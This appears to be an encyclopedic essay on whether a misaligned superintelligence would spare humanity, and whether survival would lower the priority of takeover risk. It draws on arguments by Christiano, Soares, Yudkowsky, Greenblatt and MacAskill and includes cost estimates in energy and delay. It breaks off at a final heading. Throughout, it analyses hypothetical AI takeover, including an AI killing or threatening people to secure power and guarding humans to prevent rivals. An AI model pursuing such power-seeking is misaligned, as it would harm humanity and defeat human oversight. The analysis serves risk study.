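# Whether likely human survival under a misaligned AI would lower the priority of AI risk

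## The question and the terms it depends on

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world without human consent. Researchers who worry about it are mostly thinking of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual argument in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). It holds that some future systems will pursue goals, and that many of them will tend to seek money, technology and political influence because these help with almost any goal. Systems that outperform people in most domains and already run much of the economy might succeed. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. Still, researchers have no agreed way to align or control advanced AI, and leading experts regard the risk of takeover as substantial, according to *Preparing for the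 Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

Fear of human extinction has driven much of the discussion of AI risk. Some researchers who take the risk seriously still think people would probably survive an AI takeover. If they are right, should preventing a takeover be a lower priority?

### An argument in three steps

One argument for worrying less is that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth, which is a very small part of what it could eventually use. Even slight kindness, a willingness to devote a tiny share of one's resources to what existing weaker beings want, would therefore keep people alive. On this argument, a takeover is less bad than those who warn of it say, and preventing it is less urgent.

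The philosopher William MacAskill summarized the first two steps in a May 2026 comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He wrote that sustaining the human species would take a tiny fraction of the resources in the solar system alone, and that an AI that wants power need not kill everybody to get it, so "any tiny motivation is enough" to keep people alive. The AI might care about people a little for their own sake, feel something like nostalgia, keep promises it made to win human allies, or want humans around for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt argues similarly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), but pays more attention to how people could die anyway, for instance in fighting during a takeover.

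Others reject the second step. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and because humans who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. Greenblatt agrees that people would die if the AI had no motive to keep them alive, but the two disagree about how easily a small motive could arise. Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Greenblatt thinks a small motive is likely, either from the AI's own preferences or because some other party would give it something in exchange for sparing people.

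Even if Greenblatt and MacAskill are right about this, the third step does not follow. The first two steps concern whether people stay alive, while the third concerns how bad a takeover would be. Connecting them requires a further premise about value, that deaths would account for a large part of what is lost in a takeover. Someone could accept every physical and psychological claim in the argument and still reject that premise.

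Some prominent people who argue that humans may well survive a misaligned AI still reject the conclusion that this lowers the priority of AI risk. MacAskill says in the same comment thread that AI safety is about who guides the future, since AI systems would spread to the stars whether or not humans lived. Greenblatt thinks that even a large change in the estimated chance of extinction probably shouldn't change people's actions much. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued against Soares in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that AI may well care a little about humans. He added that a takeover would be a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake, even if it did not kill billions.

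The third step is easier to accept for someone whose concern about AI was always about extinction. Hutchinson writes as a longtermist, meaning she thinks effects on the very long-run future matter most in many of today's most important decisions. She argues that most attempts to influence the far future fade within years or centuries, whereas the effects of extinction clearly last. If a misaligned AI would leave people alive, this argument alone no longer gives the main reason for ranking takeover so high. But Hutchinson allows that she may have focused too much on extinction compared with other lasting changes.

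### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

A misaligned AI is one whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Greenblatt adds the condition that no other group of humans controls it. This condition distinguishes AI takeover from a second danger, that an AI which faithfully does what humans want gives extraordinary power to the humans who direct it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two dangers as a dilemma. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might be just as frightening as an AI takeover, but would not count as one under this definition.

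Greenblatt also defines "takeover" narrowly, as AI systems seizing effectively all the power that Earth's civilization holds. He excludes cases where the systems buy their power from humans in deals that they largely honour, and futures where digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share. A takeover could still involve more than one AI system. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that many systems could compete with one another and still leave humans with nothing, much as chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person rules the world.

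Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Bales divides a broader idea of disempowerment into three forms. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who drills a willing team for its own good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilization. This form is closest to disempowerment as defined here.

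Disenfranchisement can occur without incapacitation or extinction, which matters for the argument that an AI would keep humans alive because doing so would take few of its resources. An AI that spent a small share of its resources on people might leave them healthy, well fed and free in their daily lives, while it alone decided what happened everywhere else. Slight kindness could therefore prevent extinction and incapacitation but not disenfranchisement, because returning control of civilization would require the AI to give up much more. Survival would not be entirely secure either, because, as Bales observes, one present safeguard against extinction is that people who care about humanity's continuation make many of the decisions.

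Authors use "extinction" in different senses. Greenblatt uses it to mean that every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. If an AI changes a person without informed consent in a way the person would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brain to approve of the AI, he counts that as death. He does not count people as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into computers.

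Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the premature extinction of all intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, not just of humans. She reasons that if another species with the same capacity for thought and welfare replaced humanity, the change need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. By that definition, a sentient AI civilization could kill every human without extinction having occurred. The question of whether people would survive a takeover therefore needs the narrower sense of human extinction.

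### Dying and having a bad future

In 2023 Christiano complained that people who asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI were combining several questions. He gave separate probabilities for dying and for having a bad future. He thought AI systems might take over without killing everyone, and he still expected that outcome to be pretty bad. He also distinguished dying in a takeover from dying soon afterwards of something else, such as a more destructive kind of war, while technology was changing very fast.

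The term for the worst kind of bad future is existential catastrophe. It comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), which calls a risk existential if it threatens either to cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. The second condition can be met without any deaths. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the example that best fits a merciful AI, in which a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as humans have conserved the giant panda. This would be an existential catastrophe even though the species survives.

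The claim that every permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe of this kind is disputable. Carlsmith makes it the last premise in his argument for existential risk from AI and lists ways it might be false. Highly intelligent minds might converge on similar goals. The AI systems that displaced humans might be conscious and happy, satisfy their own preferences, or share some human values. He finds it implausible that AI systems would converge on good goals just because those goals are right, and does not try to settle the other possibilities. He also notes that sharing power with AI may be the right path if people choose it knowingly.

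Anyone convinced by one of these possibilities has a reason to think a takeover would be less bad. But that reason concerns what the AI systems would do with the future, so it would hold even if no humans survived.

### What priority means

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, commonly judge a problem's priority by its size, how far extra work would reduce it (tractability), and how little work it already receives (neglectedness). Neglect raises a problem's priority because the first few people to work on it can usually pick the most useful tasks.

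Human survival would reduce the size of the problem by making a takeover less harmful, but it would not change the chance of a takeover. Its effects on tractability and neglectedness are indirect, and it is harder to tell whether they would raise or lower the priority of AI risk. A participant in the online *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) observed that more people will join an effort to prevent extinction than an effort to improve the far future in other ways, which makes work against extinction easier to advance and the other work more neglected. MacAskill accepted that framing. If the public came to think of takeover as survivable, then, work on AI risk might lose allies, and each remaining worker might matter more.

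Hutchinson notes that more people now work on alignment, which may make each additional researcher less useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse think takeover risk is still much more neglected than it should be.

### The loss from a takeover

A little algebra shows exactly where survival enters. Let the future that humanity could expect without a takeover be worth 1. Let q be the chance of human extinction given that a takeover happens. Let v_s be the share of the future's value that remains, on average, if humans survive the takeover, and v_e the share that remains if they die out. The expected loss from a takeover is

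L = 1 − [q v_e + (1 − q) v_s]

The bracket is the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and the loss is whatever that average leaves out. Rearranging the terms gives

L = (1 − v_s) + q (v_s − v_e)

The first part is the loss from a takeover that humans survive, which is everything they might otherwise have done with the future. The second part is the additional loss from extinction, and it is the only part that depends on q. Lowering q therefore reduces the total loss only in proportion to v_s − v_e, the value that human survival would preserve.

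The three-step argument lacks this premise. It needs v_s − v_e to be large compared with the whole loss. If people on a spared Earth would keep most of what makes the future worth having, and an AI civilization without them would be nearly worthless, then good news about survival removes most of the loss. But if nearly all the value at stake lies in the cosmic endowment (the matter and energy in space that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use), and the AI would waste it, then humans with one planet would hold a trivial share. In that case v_s would be barely above v_e, and q could fall a long way without much effect on L. The AI might also build something splendid. Both shares would then be high and little value would be lost in a takeover, but survival would not be the reason.

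The same gap determines the value of different kinds of work. Work that makes a takeover less likely saves L for every takeover it prevents. Work that only makes a takeover less deadly saves the reduction in q multiplied by (v_s − v_e), but only if a takeover happens.

It would be a mistake to set v_e to zero by default. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. But an AI takeover that killed everyone would leave the AI systems behind, and whatever they went on to create, good or bad, would count towards v_e. Either share could be negative if the AI systems filled the future with suffering.

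Some methods of calculation settle the question implicitly. MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of any action into two parts, one from making existential catastrophe less likely and one from improving the future if no catastrophe occurs. Their formula assigns every catastrophe a value of zero. For a takeover that would be catastrophic with or without survivors, like the panda case, this assumes that v_s equals v_e, so the chance of human survival doesn't affect the result. This simplification may be harmless, but a person who thinks the panda future is much better than an empty Earth has to add the difference back into the calculation.

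The formula also simplifies by counting any takeover that does not end the species as survival. If a takeover killed half of humanity, the deaths could only be reflected in a lower v_s. The formula also treats q and v_s as separate quantities, although the reason an AI spares people may affect both. An AI that spared humans because it had absorbed some of their values might also use the rest of the universe fairly well. There would be no such hope if it kept the same number of people alive as experimental subjects.

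## Physical estimates of what sparing humanity would cost an AI

An AI that left people alive could leave them the whole Earth in natural sunlight, or only enough energy to run a civilization. Either way, it would probably also lose some time, because the fastest way to build up its industry would wreck the planet. For a patient AI without rivals, the lost time would probably be the largest loss, and it would still be less than a billionth of everything the AI could eventually have. The loss is much larger if the AI is impatient, racing other AIs, or too weak to be sure of beating humans.

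### The sunlight that falls on Earth

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with area πR², where R is Earth's radius. Earth's share of the sunlight is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, R/(2d) is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring that gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

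Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this number in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors orbit separately). Leaving a hole for Earth's light would reduce the energy the AI collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which Yudkowsky compares to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford $77, but he won't hand it over just because he is rich. The comparison works against the people Yudkowsky was answering, who thought that the size of the solar system would protect Earth by itself, but it leaves open whether an AI might have some reason of its own to let the light through.

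The comparison also assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get. An AI content with a few gigawatts would not need to enclose the Sun, but it takes only one AI that always wants more energy to put Earth's sunlight at risk. Yudkowsky argues that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, and that an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always further.

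### The energy that people use

People could survive without natural sunlight. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on what superintelligence would mean for animals, puts humanity's energy use at about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun's output at about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. By those figures, humanity uses about one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output. MacAskill's 2026 comment gave one part in 10 trillion for all of current civilization, which agrees to within a factor of about two.

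The bare minimum of energy needed is lower still. A human body uses about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body. That is about one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output, although keeping people alive would actually take more energy because growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it.

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, which is nearly 10,000 times as much energy as civilization uses. Most of that sunlight warms the land and oceans, drives the weather and feeds wild plants. If an AI provided only the energy people now use, it would need just one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output, but Earth would no longer be a living planet, and people would have to live in closed habitats with artificial heat and light.

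### A hole that has to follow Earth

Earth moves around the Sun, so a fixed hole in the sphere of collectors would light it only briefly each year. *Welfare biology and AI* describes two solutions. The AI could fit its collectors with engines and sensors so that each one moves aside when it would block Earth's light. The hole would then travel with Earth and take up about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the collecting area at any moment. Or the AI could use simple collectors and leave a permanent ring-shaped gap as wide as Earth looks from the Sun. The ring's share of the sphere is Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun (R/d), or about one part in 23,000, which is about 94,000 times the share taken up by the moving hole.

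Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, the same kind of geometry implies that a hole large enough for people on Earth to see the whole Sun would take up about one part in 70,000 of the sphere, and a permanent ring-shaped gap would take up about 0.7%. A second layer of collectors further out could catch most of the light that came through the gap and missed Earth, so the AI might recover much of this loss.

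Heat is a harder problem, because the collectors would give off infrared radiation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, observed that Earth might receive about as much heat from the swarm as from the Sun. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would warm. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could supply 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 degrees Celsius. Unless the AI could shield Earth or direct the heat elsewhere, keeping the planet habitable might mean giving up most of the Sun's power.

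Someone would also have to maintain the gap between collectors that lets sunlight reach Earth. Collectors would fail and drift into it, so an AI that lost interest in Earth could block its sunlight without deciding to.

But even the Sun's energy is a tiny part of what an AI could eventually use. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the combined power of all the stars within reach at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, 10²⁰ times the Sun's. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that total. An AI's main reason to care about the Sun would be that it needs the Sun's energy to get started, and a slower start delays everything that comes after.

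### The cost of delay

Christiano and Greenblatt both think that sparing people would disadvantage an AI mainly by delaying it. Christiano made this point in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he argued that rapid industrial growth would probably ruin Earth's climate before a Dyson sphere became a problem.

Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. According to *Welfare biology and AI*, waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth receives would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. That is roughly 95 times humanity's present energy use, which an industry starting at today's size and doubling every year would reach in under seven years. A few more doublings would make the surface very hard to live on. An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have to slow its industrial growth, protect them from the heat,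 or move its industry into space earlier than it otherwise would.

The essay works through a design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines take Mercury apart for material over 31 years and block little of Earth's sunlight until year 27. If progress fell in proportion to the energy given up, leaving Earth its sunlight would mean doing without 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the power, which would delay the AI by less than half a second over the 31 years.

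Christiano guesses that protecting people from the industrial growth itself would take more like a month than a year. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks it would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither derives his estimate from a model of the AI's industry, and Christiano says the answer depends heavily on how fast AI progress goes. If progress were very fast, as MIRI pictures it, he would expect hours or days, though he finds that picture implausible.

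The loss from a given delay is easier to calculate. The space between distant groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Some galaxies are already so far away that a signal sent today at the speed of light could never reach them. Ord calls everything closer than this the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. On a map that factors out the expansion of space, its boundary moves inward by about one light year every year. Once the boundary has passed a galaxy, no ship that leaves later can reach it.

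The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a very small percentage cut in the radius reduces the volume by three times that percentage. The share of the affectable universe lost each year is therefore about

3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. His figure implies the following losses for delays of different lengths.

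| Delay before expansion begins | Share of reachable galaxies lost for good |
|---|---|
| One day | about 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | about 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | about 1 in 5 billion |
| One million years | about 1 in 5,000 |
| One billion years | about 1 in 5 |

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing people. On these figures, that range corresponds to a delay of five years down to two days. Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth also fits. A month's delay would lose the AI over a billion billion times as much of what it could reach as leaving Earth its sunlight would, so the familiar argument about a hole in the Dyson sphere concerns the smaller loss.

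The calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this model, and if the acceleration stopped, a delay might not put any galaxies permanently out of reach. He also finds that a given delay would lose nearly the same proportion of the reachable galaxies at any ship speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

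Ord was asking whether humanity should hurry into space, and he concluded that it needn't. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the ships' speed, the chance of success or the quality of what settlers achieved by even one part in 5 billion. A patient AI could reason the same way. If it learned anything useful for its expansion while making room for people, it might lose nothing overall from the delay.

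### What a small payment would buy

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research distinguish three ways an AI could keep people alive. Preserving Earth, by which he means avoiding catastrophic damage to its environment, would use the most resources, though he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people's bodies alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere outside would use less. Scanning people's brains and running their minds on computers would use the least, and might take about a trillionth or less.

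Researchers often use a trillionth of an AI's resources as an example of how little it would need to care about people. But by Ord's figures, a trillionth would cover less than two days of delay, and a month would take about 17 times as much. So an AI willing to devote exactly a trillionth to people might upload them and let the Earth be destroyed, if preserving the planet really required a month's delay. Many people would regard being uploaded as dying, and under Greenblatt's definition, uploading people without their consent counts as death.

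Even the options that use fewer resources require the AI to act. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* imagined an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival. If machines are quickly taking the planet apart, air, food and a safe place to live become complicated products that someone has to make, and one dollar may not cover them. This is a good reason to ask how much an AI cares about people, not only whether it does. But it doesn't change the physical estimates much, because shelters for 8 billion people would still take a tiny share of the resources of an AI that controlled the whole solar system.

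### An AI that does not care at all

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no motive to keep people alive could harvest both the Sun and Earth's biosphere, even though most of the resources it needs are elsewhere, such as in asteroids. It would have a reason to harvest the biosphere as long as living things contain more energy than it takes to collect them. He recalls, without having redone the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. The extra energy could speed up the AI's probes and let them get to galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

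If the AI left the biosphere alone but enclosed the Sun, people would still die. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that the Earth's surface would freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries.

Soares's other reason was that humans might build a rival superintelligence. He expects killing people to be easier than monitoring them indefinitely while they look for ways to evade it.

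Trade would not necessarily save people either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but MIRI's essay points out that this assumes both sides go on existing. Horses were still useful after the car was invented, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. If an AI could produce more with Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in return for it, the AI would gain more by taking the light. Some commenters on LessWrong objected that war usually involves greater losses than compromise, and that AIs will start out inside an existing system of law and property. This objection has some force while humans can still fight back or enforce a contract, but much less once an AI holds effectively all power.

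Christiano's reply to Soares was mainly about scale. He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error compared with the losses from delay. Soares's own figure supports this, since ten days of the sunlight that falls on Earth carries as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano thought the danger of a rival was small too, at least for a very powerful AI. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

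Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, argued in the same thread that policing humans would take little energy compared with what their bodies need. The AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and the guards could also run the humans' habitat. Even if each person had ten guards, each using as much power as a human body, the guards would need only 8 trillion watts in total, less than half of what civilization uses today. They would need no new technology, since the AI society would already be using equally secure systems everywhere else.

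None of this would protect people from a wholly indifferent AI, but it does show that even a very weak reason to spare them could be decisive. Christiano noted that a tiny preference for humans to die would also outweigh whatever the AI stood to gain in resources. Estimates of energy cannot settle whether a superintelligence would have either preference.

### When the price stops being tiny

The estimates so far assume that the AI has already won and can wait with little loss. If several AIs are competing, one of them can lose a great deal by waiting, even though they would lose almost nothing as a group. Suppose that two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the galaxies in proportion to the size of their industries. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half as large as its rival's, and its share of the galaxies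 falls from a half to a third. If both pause, their shares stay equal and each loses only one part in 60 billion.

Christiano considers conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI at war might need to grow as fast as possible, or to seize resources that people depend on, to avoid defeat. Greenblatt estimates that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity, but he makes an exception for AIs that are in an industrial race and can't coordinate. Rival AIs would have a strong interest in agreeing to slow down, but they would need a way to check that everyone complied. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one of the main reasons to think an AI might give up a lot by sparing humanity becomes less important.

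A weak AI, by contrast, might have to kill people to win. It could threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or it might find no other way to be sure they were harmless. For this reason, Greenblatt expects a takeover to be deadlier if the AI is less powerful. Killing most people might also help an AI keep power that was not yet secure. Even failed takeover attempts could be deadly, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that one saw an advantage in, say, starting a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a practical reason to limit deaths.

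People would have little protection during the takeover, even though sparing them would take few resources, because the AI would be weighing their lives against its chance of winning. Even a one in a thousand improvement in that chance would be worth far more to it than the galaxies lost through a month's delay. Greenblatt therefore thinks a very small motive to keep people alive would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, although the AI might be able to keep them alive if that was one of its main aims.

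Even an AI without enemies would lose more by waiting if it were impatient. An AI that valued the future 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 of that value by waiting a month, about 50 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of just over a thousandth of a percent a year would be enough to reach one part in a million. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of what they want might lose its value before they had finished. They would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

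Some AIs might care about Earth in particular. Christiano mentions one that wants to turn this planet into a giant data centre, and for that AI the rest of the universe would be no substitute. Greenblatt also worries about an AI that is slightly motivated to save people but never gets around to it. Human organizations are bad at pursuing very small goals that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, since even an easy task takes some attention and planning. He thinks an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might be better able to manage this than humans are, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

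## Evidence from humans and present AI systems about slight kindness

A patient AI without rivals would give up so little by sparing people that even a very weak motive to do so could decide whether they live. Nobody has a misaligned superintelligence to study for such a motive, so researchers have argued from the minds they can observe. In 2023 they relied mostly on evidence from humans, but they now also use evidence from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

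### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Christiano made the best-known case for slight kindness in 2023, in a long exchange with Soares. He used "kindness" to mean concern for what weaker beings themselves want. Someone who only likes how cows look in a field isn't being kind in this sense, because prettier artificial cows would satisfy them too. Christiano thinks most people also care a little about what the actual cows want. They will kill cows when it helps them do something else they value, but not for an arbitrarily small gain.

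Christiano estimates that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to kindness. As he read them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A millionth would be about $100 million a year. If a month's delay loses an AI one part in 60 billion of what it could reach, an AI willing to give up a millionth out of kindness would accept a loss 60,000 times as large.

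Humans are only one example, so Christiano also gives general reasons to expect a little kindness elsewhere. Minds with messy preferences have many chances to include some. Suppose an AI has 1,000 motives, each with a one in 1,000 chance of including some care for weak beings. If the motives arise independently, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63%. If they all come from a single source and are kind or unkind together, the chance is only 0.1%. The argument is therefore stronger the more independent an AI's motives are.

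His other reason is that selection can hardly act against such a small preference. An agent that gives away a trillionth of its resources is only a trillionth worse off in any competition, and that disadvantage is too small for evolution or AI training to eliminate the preference. Whether a mind has this much kindness would then depend on accidents of how it formed. This undercuts any claim that competition must eliminate slight kindness, but it doesn't guarantee that a mind will have it in the first place.

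One objection to using humans as evidence is that people may be asking about kindness only because humans happen to be kind. Every species might think its own quirks were natural and expect to find them everywhere. Christiano replies that this would be a good objection to someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, so humans didn't choose the question because of their own quirks. This seems right, but a single example is only decent evidence that kindness is not a one-in-a-trillion accident, and much weaker evidence that it is common.

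Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many particulars of human history. By Christiano's account, he lists about ten, including the need to trade favours, the habit of living among allies, and the use of empathy to predict what others will do. Yudkowsky thinks evolved aliens would probably lack some of these, and an AI nearly all of them. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list, arguing that if ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds probably have their own mix of such influences, and the sum of many small influences tends to vary less than a single large one.

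Soares worries more specifically that an AI could learn to predict human pain very accurately without the pain mattering to it at all. People may feel empathy because they predict one another's feelings with the same mental machinery that produces their own, so that imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. An AI might represent itself and humans in quite different ways. Christiano answers that other influences favour kindness in AIs, because developers train them to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and reward them for behaving kindly. He accepts that arguments like Soares's might lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but doesn't see how they could bring it close to zero.

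### What the Arnault analogy was meant to show

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault and his $77 is narrower than the direct answer to Christiano it appears to be. In a note added to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains that he meant that a powerful mind will not give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal in which it has no interest. He was not accusing Arnault of never having done any good.

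He adds that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on one thing after another, $77 at a time, he would be very unlikely to pay for any particular thing. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion payments, and there are far more possible things to buy. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but he would do so almost entirely because he wanted it, and very little because he is rich.

Christiano can accept all of this, and he agrees that the AI would need a motive to keep humans alive. But he doesn't think human survival is like a cause drawn at random from trillions. The AI would have originated among humans, learned from them and dealt with them as important actors in its world. He thinks there are many plausible ways for such a mind to end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it.

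### The many ways of caring a little

Soares's main objection concerns what the AI would care about. He concedes that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" can mean many things. An AI might grant people's wishes as stated, so that only the most careful wishers survived the results. It might instead go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests, or what they would want after long reflection. Soares also asks whether such an AI would let a baby grow up.

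Soares and Yudkowsky developed the objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's central claim is that AI companies grow their systems by training and cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. An AI that people trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something only loosely related to helpfulness. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 5*) adds that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, so an AI would have little reason to keep them unless it cared about them in particular.

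In a page of the supplement called *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that an AI which behaves nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice, and would therefore give humanity a respectable share of the future. They argue that there is no single scale from unkind to kind. They imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so might repeat the same best day forever. They don't expect this outcome, because engineers who could instill all the other values could probably instill that one too.

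They expect that an AI would never acquire even a small preference for "free people getting what they want", but they then suppose, for the sake of argument, that one does. It might grant every wish within some energy budget until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals on Earth. Or it might copy everyone's mind into a computer and leave the copies alone, so that the first person to master the new environment became a permanent dictator. They offer these examples to show how wide the range of outcomes is.

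Christiano finds this picture of caring unnatural. When ordinary people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, the people ask them what they want and try something else. If the creatures say they don't want to be murdered, people don't murder them. Respecting someone's wishes usually involves leaving them some control over their own life, which doesn't require a complete theory of human values. Another participant in the exchange added that an AI afraid of doing harm could leave people alone.

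Soares answered that the danger is subtler than unwelcome help. Because humans don't have very consistent preferences, he said, they might agree to every step with a powerful and obliging AI and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Christiano replied that the question was whether they would end up somewhere they considered as bad as death.

Unlimited wishes would probably kill everyone, and the nematodes' paradise might well have no room for people. But a world frozen in the values of the 2020s would be full of living humans, and so, in a way, would the digital dictatorship. Much of what Soares and Yudkowsky describe would therefore lower v_s, the value that remains if humans survive a takeover, and would do less to raise q, the chance of extinction. The exception is an AI that changes people so much that they would regard the change as death, which Greenblatt counts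 as killing them. During the 2023 exchange, Soares himself came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred.

### Whether humans are kind in the required sense

If satisfying weak beings' preferences is a narrow target, humans may miss it too. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into wiser creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien civilization would likewise want to teach it something. So a powerful agent may not satisfy a weaker being's preferences even when doing so takes few resources, because it may prefer a similar option that takes no more.

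The supplement to the book applies this to conservation. People who love nature might still, if they could, get rid of the insect larvae that eat other animals alive, or at least make the larvae anaesthetise their prey. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that liked preserving humans would probably also want to change some things about them.

Human behaviour gives Christiano less support here than his figure of a millionth suggests. People kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. Christiano can explain this, because people benefit a good deal from eating them, and he doesn't claim that slight kindness would outweigh that. But many conservation projects protect a species or a landscape rather than give individual animals what they want, which shows that people can spend heavily on weaker creatures while giving little thought to what those creatures would choose.

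Animals also can't object in words, whereas Christiano's comparison is with a weaker species that could talk to humans and had preferences about as consistent as human ones. Humans have never met such a species, but human societies of very unequal power have often met each other. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans who reached the Americas could become richer by taking land than by trading for it. Because the land was worth a great deal, those encounters are a poor guide to what people do when they have almost nothing to gain. They are better evidence about a takeover itself, when an AI might have much to gain from killing people.

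### Kindness that prefers a substitute

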